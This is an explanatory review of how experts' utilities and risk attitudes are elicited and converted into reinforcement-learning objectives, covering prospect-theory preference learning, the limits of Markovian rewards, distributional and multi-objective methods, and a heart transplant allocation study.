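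Another easy but partial fix is to use gambles with about a one-third chance of the better outcome. On average, people neither overweight nor underweight that probability, so these gambles should distort the measured utilities less than coin tosses do. This doesn't correct for an individual expert whose weighting is unusual.

### What a learner gets wrong if it ignores risk attitude

Many learning systems infer what people want from pairwise comparisons, and the usual methods assume expected utility. Tung and colleagues examined what happens when this assumption fails for a robot that moves among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. If a user treats a 1% risk of collision as though it were 8%, a learner that assumes expected utility will conclude that she minds collisions about eight times as much as she does. The robot will then be far too cautious when every option makes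 a collision likely and it has to weigh that risk against something else.

Tung and colleagues simulated a robot in corridors, crossings, doorways and open spaces. In each scene, the robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and they simulated each action 50 times to estimate its outcome distribution. Five features described an outcome: the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness of the path and number of collisions. Simulated teachers compared pairs of actions and preferred the one with the higher value V more reliably when the difference in V was larger, following the same choice formula that Cooper and colleagues fitted to their survey. One teacher's V was expected utility with fixed weights on the five features. The other teachers used the same weights but followed cumulative prospect theory,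 either with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values or with stronger loss aversion and probability weighting (λ = 3 and γ = 0.5).

Tung and colleagues then trained two learners on the comparisons. The first assumed expected utility and estimated only the feature weights. The second estimated the weights and the prospect-theory parameters together. The researchers measured each learner's regret in new scenes relative to the teacher's own choice.

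Which learner did better depended on the teacher. When the teacher followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner had substantially lower regret than the simpler learner, and its regret kept falling with more data. When the teacher followed expected utility, the simpler learner did better, because the prospect-theory learner's additional parameters gave it more ways to fit limited data incorrectly.

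The experiment had no human subjects, and Tung and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. Each teacher followed a model that one of the learners already assumed, so the experiment measures how much worse a learner does when it assumes the wrong model. It can't show which model is right for people. Under the regret measure, a learner also succeeded when it chose what the teacher would choose, which is the right standard only if the robot should copy the user's probability weighting.

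The study points to a gap in how developers collect preferences. Standard queries often show one fixed trajectory for each of two options, although a robot's actions can have many possible outcomes. Comparing guaranteed outcomes reveals nothing about a user's attitude to risk, however many comparisons the user makes.

### Inferring risk attitude from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's objective from what she does, and most versions assume that she maximises the expected total reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume instead that she chooses a policy to maximise

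E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each step. The rewards describe the task and U describes her attitude to risk. A straight U makes her indifferent to risk, one that flattens out makes her cautious, and one that steepens makes her seek risk.

This model allows earlier results to affect later choices. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a person who can take €50 for certain or gamble on getting €150 or nothing. They expect most people who have already earned €1,000 to gamble, and most who have earned nothing to take the €50. A standard model can't represent this, because its best action depends only on the current situation, not on how much the person has earned so far.

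To find out whether people behave this way, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point of a five-step problem with money as the reward. Ten gave answers that depended on their earnings so far. This is evidence against the standard model, but weaker evidence for the new one. The sample was small, and a person's choices might depend on her earnings for reasons unrelated to a stable U, such as treating recent winnings as money she can afford to lose.

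Even if the model is right and the rewards are known, behaviour in one environment is usually compatible with many utilities. An expert who chooses a certain 800 cures over a 90% chance of 1,000 reveals only that u(800) is at least 0.9. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities that both explain the observed behaviour may have no optimal policy in common once the rewards or the probabilities change. They also prove that a policy that is almost perfect under one of them may be poor under the other, even in the original environment. An imitator that picks one of the compatible utilities arbitrarily may therefore fail to reproduce the expert's attitude to risk.

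Observing the expert in more environments narrows the set of utilities that could explain her behavior. If the analyst knew all her optimal policies for every possible set of probabilities and rewards, and the problem had at least three states, two actions and two steps, only one U would remain. No analyst will have such data, so the theorem shows only that the ambiguity can be removed in principle. For practical use, Lazzati and Metelli provide one algorithm that checks whether a proposed utility is compatible with the demonstrations and another that finds a compatible utility.

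Unique identification also depends on the person being an expected-utility maximiser. The model has no weighting function, so any misjudged probability would again be confused with the shape of U. The model takes the rewards as given, so someone must already know what the expert is trying to achieve. Learning both the rewards and U from behaviour is harder, and Lazzati and Metelli leave that problem open.

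### Designing questions that separate the candidates

In Cheng and colleagues' method, the analyst designs the options, observes the agent's choice and uses it to design the next question, rather than waiting for informative situations to arise. The agent has a cost function, which measures how bad each outcome is, and a spectral risk measure. In a version with repeated decisions, the agent also has a discount factor. The analyst tries to identify all of these from a finite list of candidates.

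Two well-chosen questions are enough to distinguish the three explanations of the health ministry expert's choices, if one of them is correct and she answers without error. The first is a choice between 50 certain cures and a 1% chance of 1,000. She takes this gamble if she weights probabilities, since it is then worth 79 certain cures to her, and refuses it under the other two explanations. The second is a choice between 300 certain cures and a 50% chance of 1,000. She refuses this gamble under a curved utility, which makes it worth 189 certain cures, but accepts it under the mean and worst tenth, which makes it worth 431.

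Cheng and colleagues prove that such a question exists for any two different candidates in their setting if there are at least three levels of cost and some technical conditions hold. With only two levels, such as success and failure, everyone chooses the option with the smaller chance of failure, so attitudes to risk can't be inferred from their choices. For each candidate, the algorithm adds up the regret that the expert's choices would have caused her if that candidate were correct. It then assigns the candidate a confidence proportional to exp(−k × total regret). With random questions, confidence in the true candidate eventually approaches 100%.

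In a simulation with 36 candidates, learning took up to 5,000 rounds with random questions. It was much faster with questions chosen to separate the leading candidates. A larger k made the algorithm commit to a candidate sooner but risked choosing the wrong one. Learning was slower in the version with repeated decisions because the algorithm also had to find the discount factor.

The true risk attitude also has to be on the list of candidates. When Cheng and colleagues left it out, the algorithm with designed questions settled on the nearest candidate, which may be good enough if the list is fine-grained. But spectral risk measures never give extra weight to good results, so even a longer list of them wouldn't fit an expert who exaggerates small chances of a great success. The simulated agents also made no mistakes, and nobody has shown that human answers are consistent enough for this method.

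### Should a system copy or correct the expert?

Suppose the questions have established that the expert values every cure equally and weights probabilities with γ = 0.61. The ministry's AI system must choose between 776 certain cures and an 85% chance of 1,000. If it copies her weighting, it values the gamble at 719 cures and takes the certain 776, but if it corrects her weighting, it values the gamble at 850 and takes the gamble. A system that used u(776) = 0.90 with the true probabilities would also choose the certain cures here, but it would not match her choices in general, as the Allais-type pair showed.

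Wakker and Deneffe favour correction, and they developed the tradeoff method for prescriptive decision analysis, which aims to help people decide well, not just to predict what they will do. The analyst combines the utility the method reveals with the actual probabilities and asks the client to resolve any conflicting answers. In 1996 they called expected utility the dominant view of rational choice, while acknowledging objections from Allais and others.

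The reversal in the Allais-type choice gives one reason to agree with them. Suppose either programme can go ahead only if a regulator approves the treatment, and the chance of approval is 10%. Beforehand, the system compares a 10% chance of 800 cures with a 9% chance of 1,000 and prepares for the larger programme. If the regulator approves, the choice is between 800 cures for certain and a 90% chance of 1,000, and a system that copies the expert's weighting will switch to the 800. This wastes the preparation, even though the original plan already accounted for approval. The system could avoid this by committing to its first choice, but it would then go against the expert's preferences after approval.

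Repetition provides another reason. If the ministry funds 1,000 such programmes and their results are independent, taking the 90% gamble every time cures about 900,000 patients instead of 776,000, with a negligible chance of doing worse. This argument is weaker for a single enormous decision, or when one flaw could make all the programmes fail.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends caution as a reasonable way to pursue one's aims. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) quotes her argument that two people can agree on how good and how likely the outcomes are and still differ on strategy. One may think it better to guarantee something of moderate value than to make something of very high value merely possible. On this view, the weights reflect a considered judgement rather than a mistake about probability, and a system that removes them overrides that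 judgement.

Buchak's argument can justify giving the worst results additional weight even when the expert understands the probabilities perfectly. It gives less support to the weighting function with γ = 0.61, which also makes a 1% chance of 1,000 cures worth 79 certain ones. Someone who wants to guarantee a moderate result has no reason to treat a long shot as worth eight times its average value. That extra weight looks more like a difficulty with small probabilities, and it seems right to correct it.

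In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities that OpenAI helped fund, Clatterbuck and colleagues ask what these disagreements mean for AI systems that act on people's behalf. They think the answer depends on the system's role. A proxy agent, such as an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in its user's name, represents her and should generally adopt her attitude to risk. For an off-the-shelf tool, whose purpose is to produce good results, developers can set the risk attitude or offer a small menu of options, as investment firms do, and publish how each version has performed.

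Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a broker's hypothetical figures for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio grew to about $390,000, with a largest loss of 14% along the way, while an aggressive one grew to $892,000, with a largest loss of 44%. If a client cares only about her final wealth and could have stayed invested through the 44% loss, an adviser who chose the conservative portfolio served her badly. But some people value not having risks taken with their money, even when the risk pays off, so for them the risk is part of the outcome.

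Even an AI that acts as a user's proxy shouldn't always defer to the user's attitude to risk. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive far above the speed limit, since other people bear the danger. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe several compromises between full deference and a single fixed attitude, such as copying the user within set limits or starting from a default that the user can partly adjust. They also doubt that developers can measure risk attitudes precisely. Most people are cautious (56% to 81% of participants in Holt and Laury's experiments), but finer estimates vary between elicitation methods and contexts, and hypothetical choices predict real ones poorly. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore advise against treating any formal theory of risk as the truth when fitting a system to its user.

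The case for deferring to the expert's attitude to risk is weaker for the health ministry than for a personal assistant, because she isn't risking her own health or money. Respect for her autonomy gives her no special claim to impose her caution on patients. But that alone doesn't justify choosing the highest average. Buchak argues that someone who decides for several people, or for people whose risk attitudes are unknown, should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If Buchak is right, the system should be cautious for the patients' sake, and that caution shouldn't come from the expert's own weighting function.

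It therefore seems best to measure the expert's utility with a method that cancels probability weighting, estimate her risk attitude separately, and show her what each implies. She might see that she values a 1% chance of 1,000 cures as much as 79 certain cures, and decide that this is a mistake. She might also insist, after seeing the averages, that the ministry must not run a 10% risk of curing nobody. The designers can then add an explicit term for the worst tenth of cases, which patients and officials can examine and dispute. If that caution were instead hidden in u(776) = 0.90, it would look like a judgement that some patients count for less.

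## Can a learning system be trained on the elicited utility?

In reinforcement learning, a system repeatedly observes the current state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Training changes its policy to increase the expected sum of the rewards. The reward is usually Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. An elicited utility instead scores either a finished outcome, such as the total number of patients cured, or the features of a whole distribution of outcomes. Engineers therefore have to translate the utility into rewards, which is easy only if the utility is linear.

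### Linear utilities convert directly

The heart transplant expert gave a weight of 0.5 to cutting waiting-list deaths from 12% to 8%, so each percentage point is worth 0.125. If the list has 1,000 candidates a year, one death is a tenth of a percentage point, and the system should lose 0.0125 whenever a candidate dies waiting. Her weight of 0.2 for cutting the mean wait from ten months to six means that each month one candidate waits should cost 0.00005. Apart from a constant, the expected sum of these rewards over the year equals her utility for the two features, because a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sum:

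w₁·E[X₁] + w₂·E[X₂] = E[sum over steps of (w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂)],

where X₁ and X₂ are the year's totals and r₁ and r₂ are the contributions of a single step.

Her third feature, one-year survival, doesn't fit this pattern. It is one total divided by another, so a death changes the rate by less when the policy performs more transplants. The designers could instead ask her about the number of patients who die within a year of their transplant.

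They also have to check the discount factor that standard training applies to later rewards. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a death after 100 days counts 37% as much as a death today, although the expert never expressed that preference.

### The average outcome and the average utility

When a utility function is nonlinear, the average of the utilities can differ from the utility of the average outcome. Suppose a policy cures x thousand patients in one region and y thousand in another, and the expert's utility is u(x, y) = xy, which is high only if both regions benefit. A policy with a 50-50 chance of (4, 0) or (0, 4) has an expected utility of 0, because one region always gets nothing. But its average outcome is (2, 2), which has a utility of 4.

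The utility of the average outcome, u(E[X]), is called the scalarised expected return, and the average utility, E[u(X)], is called the expected scalarised return. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains when each is appropriate. A firm that processes large numbers of videos every day cares about its average speed and power consumption, so it should use the utility of the average. A patient goes through a treatment once and will never experience the average outcome, so the average utility is the right criterion for her.

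A third option is to apply the utility to each step separately and add up the results. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, but many light knocks don't amount to one severe crash. The three criteria can rank the same policies differently:

| Policy | Utility of the average | Average utility | Sum of each step's utility |
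|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four steps of one unit, alternating between regions | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One step that gives each region one unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The designers should choose the criterion that matches the questions they asked.

| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Gambles over single outcomes, including the tradeoff method and the Distribution Builder | Average utility |
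| Swing weighting or pairwise comparison of profiles that list average results | Utility of the average |
| Ratings of single events, such as a collision at a given speed | Each step's utility |

The policy questions in the life-satisfaction survey attach a utility to each person's life, so they measure average utility, with people in place of possible outcomes. They are easy to misclassify because they describe a whole population.

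The distinction matters less when totals hardly vary. A transplant system with thousands of patients may produce similar totals every year, in which case the utility of the average total is close to the average of each year's utility. The two can differ widely if a single event, such as a contaminated drug, can harm all the patients at once.

Some problems involve more than one criterion. Mertens and colleagues describe a firm that assigns three workers to tasks with toxic substances. A large dose in one day, a high total over a month and a high average over many months can each cause harm, and each calls for a different criterion. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods handle only one of these timescales at a time, but a responsible employer has to consider them all.

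### What a reward function cannot express

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. This lets an algorithm work backwards from the end, but only if past rewards don't affect which action is best now.

With a curved utility, a person's preferences about what happens next often depend on what has already happened, as in the earlier example of a person who gambles only if she has already earned €1,000. The reward for a step would then have to depend on the past too. If the utility is the square root of the total number of cures, the first 100 cures add 10 to the utility and the next 100 add 4.1, but a Markovian reward has to be the same both times if the state and action are the same.

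Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this problem is general. If two Markovian rewards rank all possible courses of events in the same order, the total of one must be a linear function of the total of the other. So no Markovian reward can have a total equal to the logarithm, the square root or an exponential function of the original total. The proof assumes a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, which covers almost all practical cases.

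They also prove that a Markovian reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. In the example of the two regions, always producing (4, 0) and always producing (0, 4) each have a utility of 0. If a reward function gives these two policies the same expected total, a coin toss between them must have that total as well. But under the utility of the average, the coin toss scores 4, which is higher than either policy. Skalse and Abate show that the same limit applies to maximising the worst-off objective and to maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold, such as the ceiling on the probability of disaster in the earlier example.

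These results apply when the reward must rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. But designers would need to know the best policy before writing that reward. Training also rarely finds the exact optimum in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

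Skalse and Abate's third limit concerns objectives about what a system could do. For example, an expert might want the system to remain able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. In any one environment, engineers can write a reward for this by listing the states from which return is possible, but no single reward works in every environment. This is an obstacle for a system that has to operate in environments its designers haven't mapped.

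In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) study when a person's preferences can be represented by a Markovian reward, which depends only on the latest step. If the person's preferences over histories meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, each step's reward can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the finished history, but each may depend on everything that happened before. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markovian reward exists if and only if the preferences also meet one further condition. Adding the same first step to any two histories must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor between 0 and 1 that may vary only with the added step.

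The square root fails this test. The utility of 800 cures exceeds that of none by 28.3. After 200 earlier cures, the difference falls to 17.5, a factor of 0.62. For 100 cures, the same 200 earlier cures reduce the difference from 10 to 3.2, a factor of 0.32.

The exponential utility 1 − e^(−ax) passes, because c earlier cures multiply every difference in utility by e^(−ac). This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, who assume a constant discount factor. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) reach a similar conclusion for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They prove that the mean and exponential utilities are essentially the only continuous objectives that algorithms can optimise exactly by working backwards, even if the algorithms track the whole distribution of future rewards.

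The proof requires such an objective to have two properties. The objective must satisfy the independence axiom, which limits it to expected utilities. Also, adding the same amount to every outcome must not reverse the order of two distributions, and only linear and exponential utility functions meet this condition.

An analyst can test the second property by offering the expert the same gamble twice, once with no cures so far and once with 1,000. If her indifference point is the same both times, an exponential utility may be adequate. In the data that Gu and colleagues used, however, exponential formulas predicted people's answers considerably worse than flexible curves did.

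The ceiling on the risk of disaster violates even independence. The second expert in the earlier example gave 66 points to a fast policy with a 3% risk of disaster and 80 points to a slow policy with a 1% risk. Suppose each policy has a 50% chance of going ahead, and that success after one year is certain if it doesn't. The risks fall to 1.5% and 0.5%, both below her ceiling of 2%, and the fast option now scores 96 points while the slow one scores about 88. An expert who means the ceiling as a firm rule may accept this reversal.

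### Adding the past to the state

If the best action depends on the past, engineers can include the relevant part of the past in the state. Lazzati and Metelli describe the standard construction, which Bäuerle and Rieder proposed in 2014. The enlarged state contains the original state and the total reward so far. The system receives no reward until the last step, when it receives the utility of the total. This reward is Markovian in the enlarged state, so ordinary algorithms can maximise the average utility.

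When utility depends on a deadline, the state has to include elapsed time. Suppose a program must find a delivery plan within an hour. A plan found after 20 minutes has a utility of 1, after 40 minutes 0.9, after 60 minutes 0.8, and later 0. The program can use a quick method, which takes 20 minutes and succeeds half the time, or a thorough method, which takes 40 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time. It can try again after a failure. Its reward is the plan's utility when it finds one, and 0 at every other step. Working backwards from the deadline gives the expected utility of each choice.

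| Minutes elapsed without a plan | Quick method | Thorough method |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0, because it finishes too late |
| 20 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.86 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85 |

The program should start with the quick method and switch to the thorough one if the quick one fails, for an expected utility of 0.86. Without elapsed time in its state, it couldn't tell the three rows apart. Its best policy would then be to use the quick method every time, for an expected utility of 0.825.

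Adding elapsed time to the state takes only three values in this program, but adding accumulated outcomes can take many more. Lazzati and Metelli warn that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of steps, because different histories can produce different totals. Engineers can round the totals to reduce the number of states, but with several objectives the state needs a total for each one.

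A reward that arrives only at the end also slows learning, because it is hard to determine which actions helped. Rewarding the increase in utility at each step, as Bowling and colleagues describe, solves part of this problem. If the state includes the accumulated total, the system can receive 10 for the first 100 cures and 4.1 for the next 100. Engineers often add further rewards as hints, but these can distort a curved utility if they are included in the total. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests treating the hints as a separate objective.

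### Objectives that need other algorithms

Enlarging the state doesn't turn the utility of the average outcome into a reward. Each result of the coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) has a utility of 0, so a reward based on a single run can't reflect the average outcome's utility of 4.

Skalse and Abate suggest a policy gradient method for such objectives if the utility is smooth, but leave developing such algorithms to future work. A policy gradient method estimates how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would affect the objective, then adjusts the parameters in the direction that improves it. For u(x, y) = xy, raising the average x increases the utility in proportion to the average y, and vice versa. If the current averages are (3, 1), the algorithm gives x a weight of 1 and y a weight of 3, and updates these weights as the averages change. *AETDICE* (2026) covers both the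 utility of the average and the average utility, and presents an offline method, which learns from data collected in advance.

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of total future reward from each state, often by storing a fixed number of equally likely values. Engineers can use it to estimate measures such as the average of the worst tenth of totals under a given policy. Marthe and colleagues prove that the error in these estimates grows at most with the square of the number of steps and shrinks as the number of stored values rises. For 70 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound requires 24,500 values to guarantee an error of at most 1 in the worst-tenth average. In an experiment on a simple 70-step chain, the errors were several times smaller than the bound but grew at the predicted rate. However, a good estimate for one policy doesn't guarantee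 that the algorithm will find the best policy. That would still require an enlarged state or a different method.

If the designers decide to copy the expert's probability weighting, they can use the method in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024). An ordinary policy gradient makes the actions in a run more likely in proportion to the run's total reward. Their method replaces this total with a number that reflects the expert's utility and how strongly she reacts to a small change in each probability. For example, suppose a policy has a 90% chance of 1,000 cures and otherwise cures nobody. With the weighting function from the previous section and γ = 0.61, the number for a successful run is 1,265, because this expert gives changes in probability close to certainty more weight than their actual size.

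Probability weighting can also make a random policy worth more than any fixed choice. With γ = 0.61 and a linear utility, 500 certain cures are worth 500 and a 58% chance of 1,000 is worth 501. A policy that takes the gamble 5% of the time and the certain cures otherwise is worth 512, because the expert overweights the small chance of 1,000 cures. It seems hard to justify choosing a treatment at random for this reason, which is another argument for correcting the weighting before training.

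Lepel and Barakat prove that, for any objective that depends only on the distribution of total reward, a policy needs to know only the current state, the accumulated reward and the elapsed time. Their algorithm is guaranteed only to approach a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best one. They also assume that the utility and weighting functions are already known, for example from experts or surveys, so they have to be elicited before training.

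Direct search requires the fewest assumptions about the objective. Engineers run each candidate policy many times in a simulator, calculate its score from the results and keep the candidates that do best. The score can include a median, a ceiling or the gap between two regions. This is practical for a policy with a few adjustable parameters, such as the weights in an organ allocation rule. Methods that only compare scores need many more simulations as the number of parameters grows, whereas the sample size needed for Lepel and Barakat's gradient estimate grows only with the logarithm of that number.

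Rare disasters increase the number of simulated runs needed. If the true risk is 2%, an estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, which is too large to tell reliably whether a policy is just above or just below a 2% ceiling. With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.14 percentage points. Any search also depends on the simulator, which may get the risk wrong.

### Learning several objectives from comparisons

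So far the designers have elicited a utility and then trained the system on it. Preference-based reinforcement learning combines the two steps by showing people pairs of trajectories (complete courses of events) and fitting a reward function to their choices. The usual version assumes that one reward function explains every answer. If an expert can't choose between a fast trajectory and a safe one, developers often discard her answer.

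*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses that answer as information. The expert can prefer either trajectory, call them equally good or call them incomparable. The model gives each trajectory a separate utility for each objective and calculates the probability of each answer from the differences in utility between the two trajectories. A preference becomes more likely as the sum of the differences moves away from zero, and incomparability becomes more likely as the differences diverge. For one choice of parameters, a trajectory whose utility is higher by 3 on both of two objectives has an 84% chance of being preferred. If its utility is higher by 3 on one and lower by 3 on the other, the expert has a 64% chance of calling the pair incomparable.

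Drago and colleagues prove that fitting any reasonable model of this kind is harder than fitting the usual one. Two trajectories should be incomparable when the first is much faster and the second much safer, or the reverse. A pair that is equal on both objectives lies between these extremes, and the expert should call the two equally good. The answer "incomparable" therefore fits well at both ends and badly in the middle, so the fitting error has a hump. An algorithm that improves the fit in small steps can get stuck on the wrong side of it. Their error bound for such a solution includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and doesn't disappear with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that avoids the problem by searching a finite number of simpler cases.

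They also prove limits on what can be learned from the answers, even with unlimited data. The sum of the objectives is always identifiable, so a system can find the policy that is best when all objectives count equally. With two objectives, the answers also determine the individual rewards, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit equally well, because the model allows the objectives to be rotated into mixtures of one another.

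This limits how far the method can replace the earlier interviews. Once the system has learned separate rewards, someone still has to decide how to trade them off. If there are two objectives, designers could label the learned rewards "speed" and "safety" and ask the expert for weights. But with three, a learned objective may blend speed, safety and cost, and a question about its weight would mean little to her. Drago and colleagues illustrate their results in a small simulated grid world with two or three objectives, which doesn't show how human experts would use the answer "incomparable". Some might choose it because the objectives conflict, and others because the question is unclear or they are tired, but the model would treat all of these answers as conflict.

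## Where has the whole path been tried, and what happened?

The whole path has four steps: asking people what they prefer, building a utility function from their answers, optimising a policy for that function, and checking the result. Zilberstein and colleagues took all four steps for heart transplants, although their policy ran only in a simulator. Researchers in software configuration and medicine have tried parts of the path, but with utilities they assumed or inferred from other data.

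### The heart transplant survey

Zilberstein and colleagues worked with clinical experts to choose six features that describe what an allocation system achieves. The weights in the table are averages from the survey.

| Feature | What it measures | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | Extra years a recipient should live compared with staying on the waiting list | 0.37 | 0.17 |
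| Waiting-list survival | Share of patients without a transplant who survive a year after listing | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant rate | Share of listed patients who receive a heart within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | Share who receive a heart among patients with blood type O or antibodies against most donors | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | Share who receive a heart among patients from distressed communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
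| Distance | Average miles a heart travels (fewer is better) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each question showed two outcome profiles, and respondents chose one or answered "too close to call". In one pair, the first profile had 95 more transplants a year, including 55 more for patients from distressed communities. The second had 0.7 more life years gained per donor and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. Yearly totals appeared next to the percentages, so respondents didn't have to convert percentage points into numbers of people.

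The respondents were 26 people from academic communities, not a panel of transplant experts. Fourteen had a doctorate, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that the country has about as many large transplant centres as the survey had respondents, but that doesn't show whether the respondents would agree with the people who run those centres. Another 22 people quit the survey after an average of eight questions. The weights therefore come from the roughly half of participants who were willing to keep comparing profiles with six features.

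Those who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The hybrid query algorithm selected the questions, with a target error of at most 0.05.

The respondents disagreed considerably. Their weights on biologically disadvantaged patients had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Since weights can't be negative, a few people must have given this feature a lot of weight while most gave it little. Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights as the objective, so the optimised policy is based on a compromise that few respondents may hold.

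### How well the weights predicted further choices

After the main survey, each respondent answered ten more questions with randomly chosen profiles. Zilberstein and colleagues checked whether each respondent's own utility function predicted their answers. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, a prediction counts as correct unless the function gives the rejected profile a utility more than 0.05 higher than the chosen one.

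| Tolerance | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

Without a tolerance, "too close to call" counts as correct only if the two utilities are exactly equal, which is too strict. The 80% figure is fairer, and guessing would get 50%. Zilberstein and colleagues describe the agreement at a tolerance of 0.1 as nearly perfect, but the policies they later compared differ by as little as 0.011, so a function could rank two of them wrongly and still pass at that tolerance.

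The remaining errors, about one answer in five, may have arisen because respondents were inconsistent or because their preferences are not linear. Asking some questions twice would help to separate these explanations. If people contradict themselves one time in five, no utility function can predict their answers much better than this one did.

Zilberstein and colleagues tested linearity differently, using language models. Thirteen respondents had explained some of their choices in writing. Three models (GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-6 Luna and Mistral 7B) predicted each person's validation answers from that person's earlier answers and explanations.

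| Method | Accuracy for these 13 people |
|---|---|
| Linear utility | 82.3% |
| Language model alone | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language model that also sees the linear weights and prediction | 72.3% to 79.2% |
| Linear utility for clear choices, language model for close ones | 74.6% to 77.7% |

The last method used the linear prediction whenever the two utilities differed by more than 0.1, so it could differ from the linear method only on close choices, where the language models evidently did worse. This is a little surprising, because a written explanation should help most with close choices.

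The results give some support to the linear utility as a practical predictor. But the best language-model result was only four answers behind the linear utility over 130 questions, and a language model's failure to use the explanations doesn't show that people's preferences are linear. A more direct test would fit a curved utility, or one in which features interact, to the same answers.

There is particular reason to test for curvature because the waiting-list survival rates in the example above, 53.5% and 67.4%, were well below those in the policy simulations that followed, which were all between 87.3% and 87.6%. Under the linear form, a percentage point is worth the same in both ranges, but a respondent who was alarmed by a survival rate of 53.5% might care much less about improving one of 87%.

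### What the optimised policy achieved

Zilberstein and colleagues turned the average weights into a policy using records of real donors and patients from January to March 2019. They first used an integer program, which searches over all possible assignments, to find the allocation with the highest utility given complete information about who would arrive and when. They then trained a small neural network to imitate those decisions without information about future arrivals. For each new heart, the policy ranks patients by their predicted gain in life years plus a correction from the network for the other five features.

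They simulated this policy on the arrivals from April to December 2019 and compared it with three others. Current US policy sorts patients into 68 tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance, then ranks them by waiting time within each tier. The greedy rule gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years. The hindsight optimum uses information about all future arrivals, so no real policy could match it.

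| | Current policy | Greedy rule | Optimised policy | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant rate | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
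| Miles per donor | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Utility as a share of the hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy clearly beats current policy on this score, but the survey was hardly needed to show that. The optimised policy is better on every feature except distance, so almost any reasonable weights would favour it. About nine tenths of its gain also comes from one feature, life years. That share is calculated using feature ranges inferred from Zilberstein and colleagues' sample prompt for the language models, which gives some differences both in ordinary units and as shares of a feature's range. The implied range for life years, for instance, is about 17 years. With these ranges, the average weights reproduce the utility differences in the table to within 0.005.

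The comparison with the greedy rule is a better test of what the elicitation added, because the greedy rule ignores the other five features. The gain over that rule is only 0.011. The optimised policy yields 0.11 fewer life years per heart, but raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for socio-economically disadvantaged patients and by 3.3 for biologically disadvantaged patients. The average respondent gave these increases little weight, though patients in those groups might not consider them small.

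The ranking of these two policies doesn't depend on precise weights. With the same estimated ranges, someone who cares only about life years and about patients from distressed communities should prefer the optimised policy if she gives distressed communities at least 7% as much weight as life years. The average respondent gave them 24% as much, so the survey's errors and disagreements are unlikely to reverse the ranking, although they could change which policy is best overall.

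The shares of 0.66, 0.92 and 0.95 are harder to interpret because they depend on the zero point of the utility scale. In this study, zero is a profile with the worst value on every feature, and the researchers chose those worst values. Measuring the share of the possible improvement over current policy avoids this problem. The greedy rule achieves 0.122 of a possible 0.158, or 77%, and the optimised policy achieves 84%. Most of the remaining gap comes from distance, since an allocator who knows where the next donors will be can send hearts to much closer patients.

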